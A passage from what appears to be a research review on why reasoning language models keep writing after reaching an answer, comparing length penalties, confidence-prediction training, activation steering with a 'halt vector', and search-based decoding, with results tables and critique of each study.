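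Their alternative splits the chain wherever the model states an answer. If a model works out 17 × 6 + 5 = 107, reconsiders, and ends on 117, the method rewards the part that leads to 107 and penalises the part that leads to 117. It also gives less credit each time the model confirms the same right answer. On four mathematics benchmarks, this raised the average accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter model from 56.95% with GRPO to 57.48%, and from 58.13% with Dr. GRPO to 59.45%. Accuracy on AIME 2025 fell by 2.8 points in the Dr. GRPO comparison, so the benefit is small and uneven. Lee, Dai and colleagues describe the model's reasoning under the new method as longer but more productive.

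Penalizing length during training is a more direct test. Jayabahu and Adeleke trained their 7-billion-parameter model with GRPO and a simple length penalty, and its chains on AMC, an American high-school competition, became only 5.9% shorter. Its confidence still levelled off at the same point. The penalty mostly cut the longest chains, especially those that had drifted to a wrong answer, while the median response grew longer. Their explanation is that a single reward for about 5,000 tokens gives the model almost no information about where it should have stopped.

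They conclude that rewards for the final result can only trim the longest chains. That goes too far, because they also cite an earlier length penalty that removed 36% of tokens on MATH while lowering the score by 2.2 points. A length penalty can clearly work, although it may need careful tuning.

Their model was distilled from R1, so it had also learned its response length by imitation. Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?*, trained the same model with ordinary GRPO. Its responses on MATH-500 shrank from 3,871 to 3,219 tokens, while accuracy rose from 91.6% to 92.0%. At least some of the overrun in distilled models therefore seems to come from imitation, and rewarding correct answers seems able to reduce it even without a length penalty.

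### A signal that the model barely uses

The best evidence for an unused signal comes from the second half of the study by Hosseini and colleagues, who trained four models to predict their own confidence scores. Each training example was a chain cut before a "Wait", followed by a sentence of the form "my confidence in the answer so far is" and a percentage. The loss applied only to the percentage, so the training never rewarded a model for writing less or for ending its chain.

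The models then solved problems in the usual way, without any question about confidence. These are averages over five benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming:

| Model | Change in tokens | Accuracy before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Nano-8B | −11.1% | 64.1% → 65.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | −10.3% | 60.8% → 60.1% |
| Qwen3-4B | −19.2% | 69.4% → 69.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | −11.1% | 71.4% → 70.8% |

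When the researchers shuffled the confidence labels or used other targets, the savings shrank or disappeared. So the savings depended on the content of the labels, not merely on training on half-finished chains.

This result is hard to explain if the only problem is the lack of a length penalty, because the new training didn't add one. It fits the idea that the model already had a usable measure of confidence, but that this measure only weakly affected its decision to stop. The training might instead have given the model a better measure. Either way, the chains of thought kept most of their length.

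Jayabahu and Adeleke looked for a direction in the activations that controls stopping. They took 457 correct chains and split each one at the point where the probability of the right answer's first token reached 90% and stayed there. For each layer, they averaged the activations after this point, subtracted the average before it, and then averaged the differences over all the chains. Scaling the result to length 1 gave the halt vector u. During generation, they changed the activations h to

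h + (α/100) · ‖h̄‖ · u

where ‖h̄‖ is the typical size of the activations, so α = 10 adds a push one tenth of that size. On 64 problems, this push had the following effects:

| Layer steered (α = 10) | Median tokens of thinking | Chains closed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4,746 | 80% | 72% |
| 6 | 981 | 77% | 14% |
| 12 | 3,685 | 75% | 28% |
| 18 | 3,256 | 83% | 56% |
| 24 | 4,619 | 78% | 72% |

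With α = 25 at layer 18, the median chain was 18 tokens and accuracy was 12%. In a separate test at layer 6, a strong push in the opposite direction kept the model from closing any chain within 12,288 tokens.

As a control, the researchers used a "value axis", a direction from earlier work that had changed how confident and how wordy another model was. It had almost no effect on length. The correlation between steering strength and length was +0.09, compared with −0.60 for the halt vector at the same layer. (The paper's summary sets the +0.09 beside a stronger figure of −0.82, but that one comes from layer 18.)

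The halt vector can therefore make the model stop, but it doesn't indicate when stopping is safe. If it did, steering at layer 18 should not have lowered accuracy by 16 points. Jayabahu and Adeleke explain that the vector separates late parts of a chain from early parts, so adding it pushes the model towards what it normally does near the end, whether or not it has an answer.

They used training to teach the model when to apply the steering. On 24 problems, they found the point at which the model, if forced to answer, first answered correctly, and trained the layers up to layer 18 to produce the steered activations from that point on. On five sets of new problems, the model then wrote 20–24% less, and accuracy changed by between −2.0 and +2.7 points. When they repeated the training with the value axis, length on AMC fell by 2%, and with a random direction it rose by 3%.

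The model also cut more from chains with a larger removable share, with a correlation of 0.70 between that share and the reduction. Twenty-four problems are very few for learning when an answer is ready, so the training probably connected stopping to something already present in the activations, even though the training points were chosen using the answer key.

Part of the reduction in tokens came from fewer chains reaching the 16,000-token limit before they finished. On AIME 2024, the original model reached that limit in 31% of attempts, and the trained model in 6%. These results all come from one small distilled model, so stopping may work differently in larger models or in those trained mainly by reinforcement learning.

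The first two explanations fit together well. If training doesn't penalize extra text, it puts little pressure on the model to strengthen the link between its confidence and the closing marker.

### Stops that sampling misses

When tokens are sampled at random, the model can keep writing even if the closing marker is the most likely next token. If the marker has a probability of 40% and no other token has more than 10%, the model still continues six times out of ten. After another sentence, the marker may no longer be likely.

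Huang and colleagues propose a broader version of this idea. They first measured where the right answer appears in the text, and found that over half of the sampled chains on MATH-500 continued with further steps afterwards. They then replaced sampling with a search that keeps m partial chains at once. At every token, the search extends each chain with its 2m most probable next tokens and keeps the m results with the highest average log-probability:

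Φ = (1/k) Σ<sub>i</sub> log P(y<sub>i</sub> | y<sub>&lt;i</sub>)

where y<sub>i</sub> is the i-th of the k tokens so far. On 100 problems from MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter distilled model did as follows:

| Method | Accuracy | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 84% | 3,419 tokens |
| Search that keeps the chains with the best average (m = 4) | 92% | 2,609 |
| Search that looks only at the newest token (m = 4) | 79% | 2,129 |

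As the search got wider, the closing marker ranked first among the possible next tokens when it appeared on the chains with the best averages. It typically ranked lower in the search based only on the newest token. Huang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models have implicit information about when to stop, but that current sampling methods hide it.

The experiment shows only that the marker is the most probable next token on the chains that the search prefers, not that ordinary sampling keeps passing over a first-ranked marker on the chains it writes. Ranking by average probability doesn't change the marker's place, because two continuations of the same chain share every token except the newest, so the average ranks them in the same order as the newest token's probability. The search also returns the first chain to close, which favours short ones, and the comparison used a sampling temperature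 of 1.0, which is more random than the 0.6 used in one of the halt-vector tests.

Greedy decoding can test whether unlucky draws cause the overrun, because it can't miss a stop that ranks first. Huang and colleagues found that it was also inefficient. It made the problem worse in tests by Jayabahu and Adeleke, whose model failed to close 53% of its chains on AIME 2024, compared with 31% under ordinary sampling. Unlucky draws are therefore the weakest of the three explanations and unlikely to be the main cause.

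The search was more useful as a source of training examples. Huang and colleagues ran GRPO again, taking two of the eight attempts at each problem from a version of the search that extends chains one step at a time. The short correct solutions it supplied were enough to make the model stop earlier, without any reward for brevity. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 2,141 tokens on MATH-500 under ordinary sampling, a third fewer than after plain GRPO, with 93.0% accuracy.
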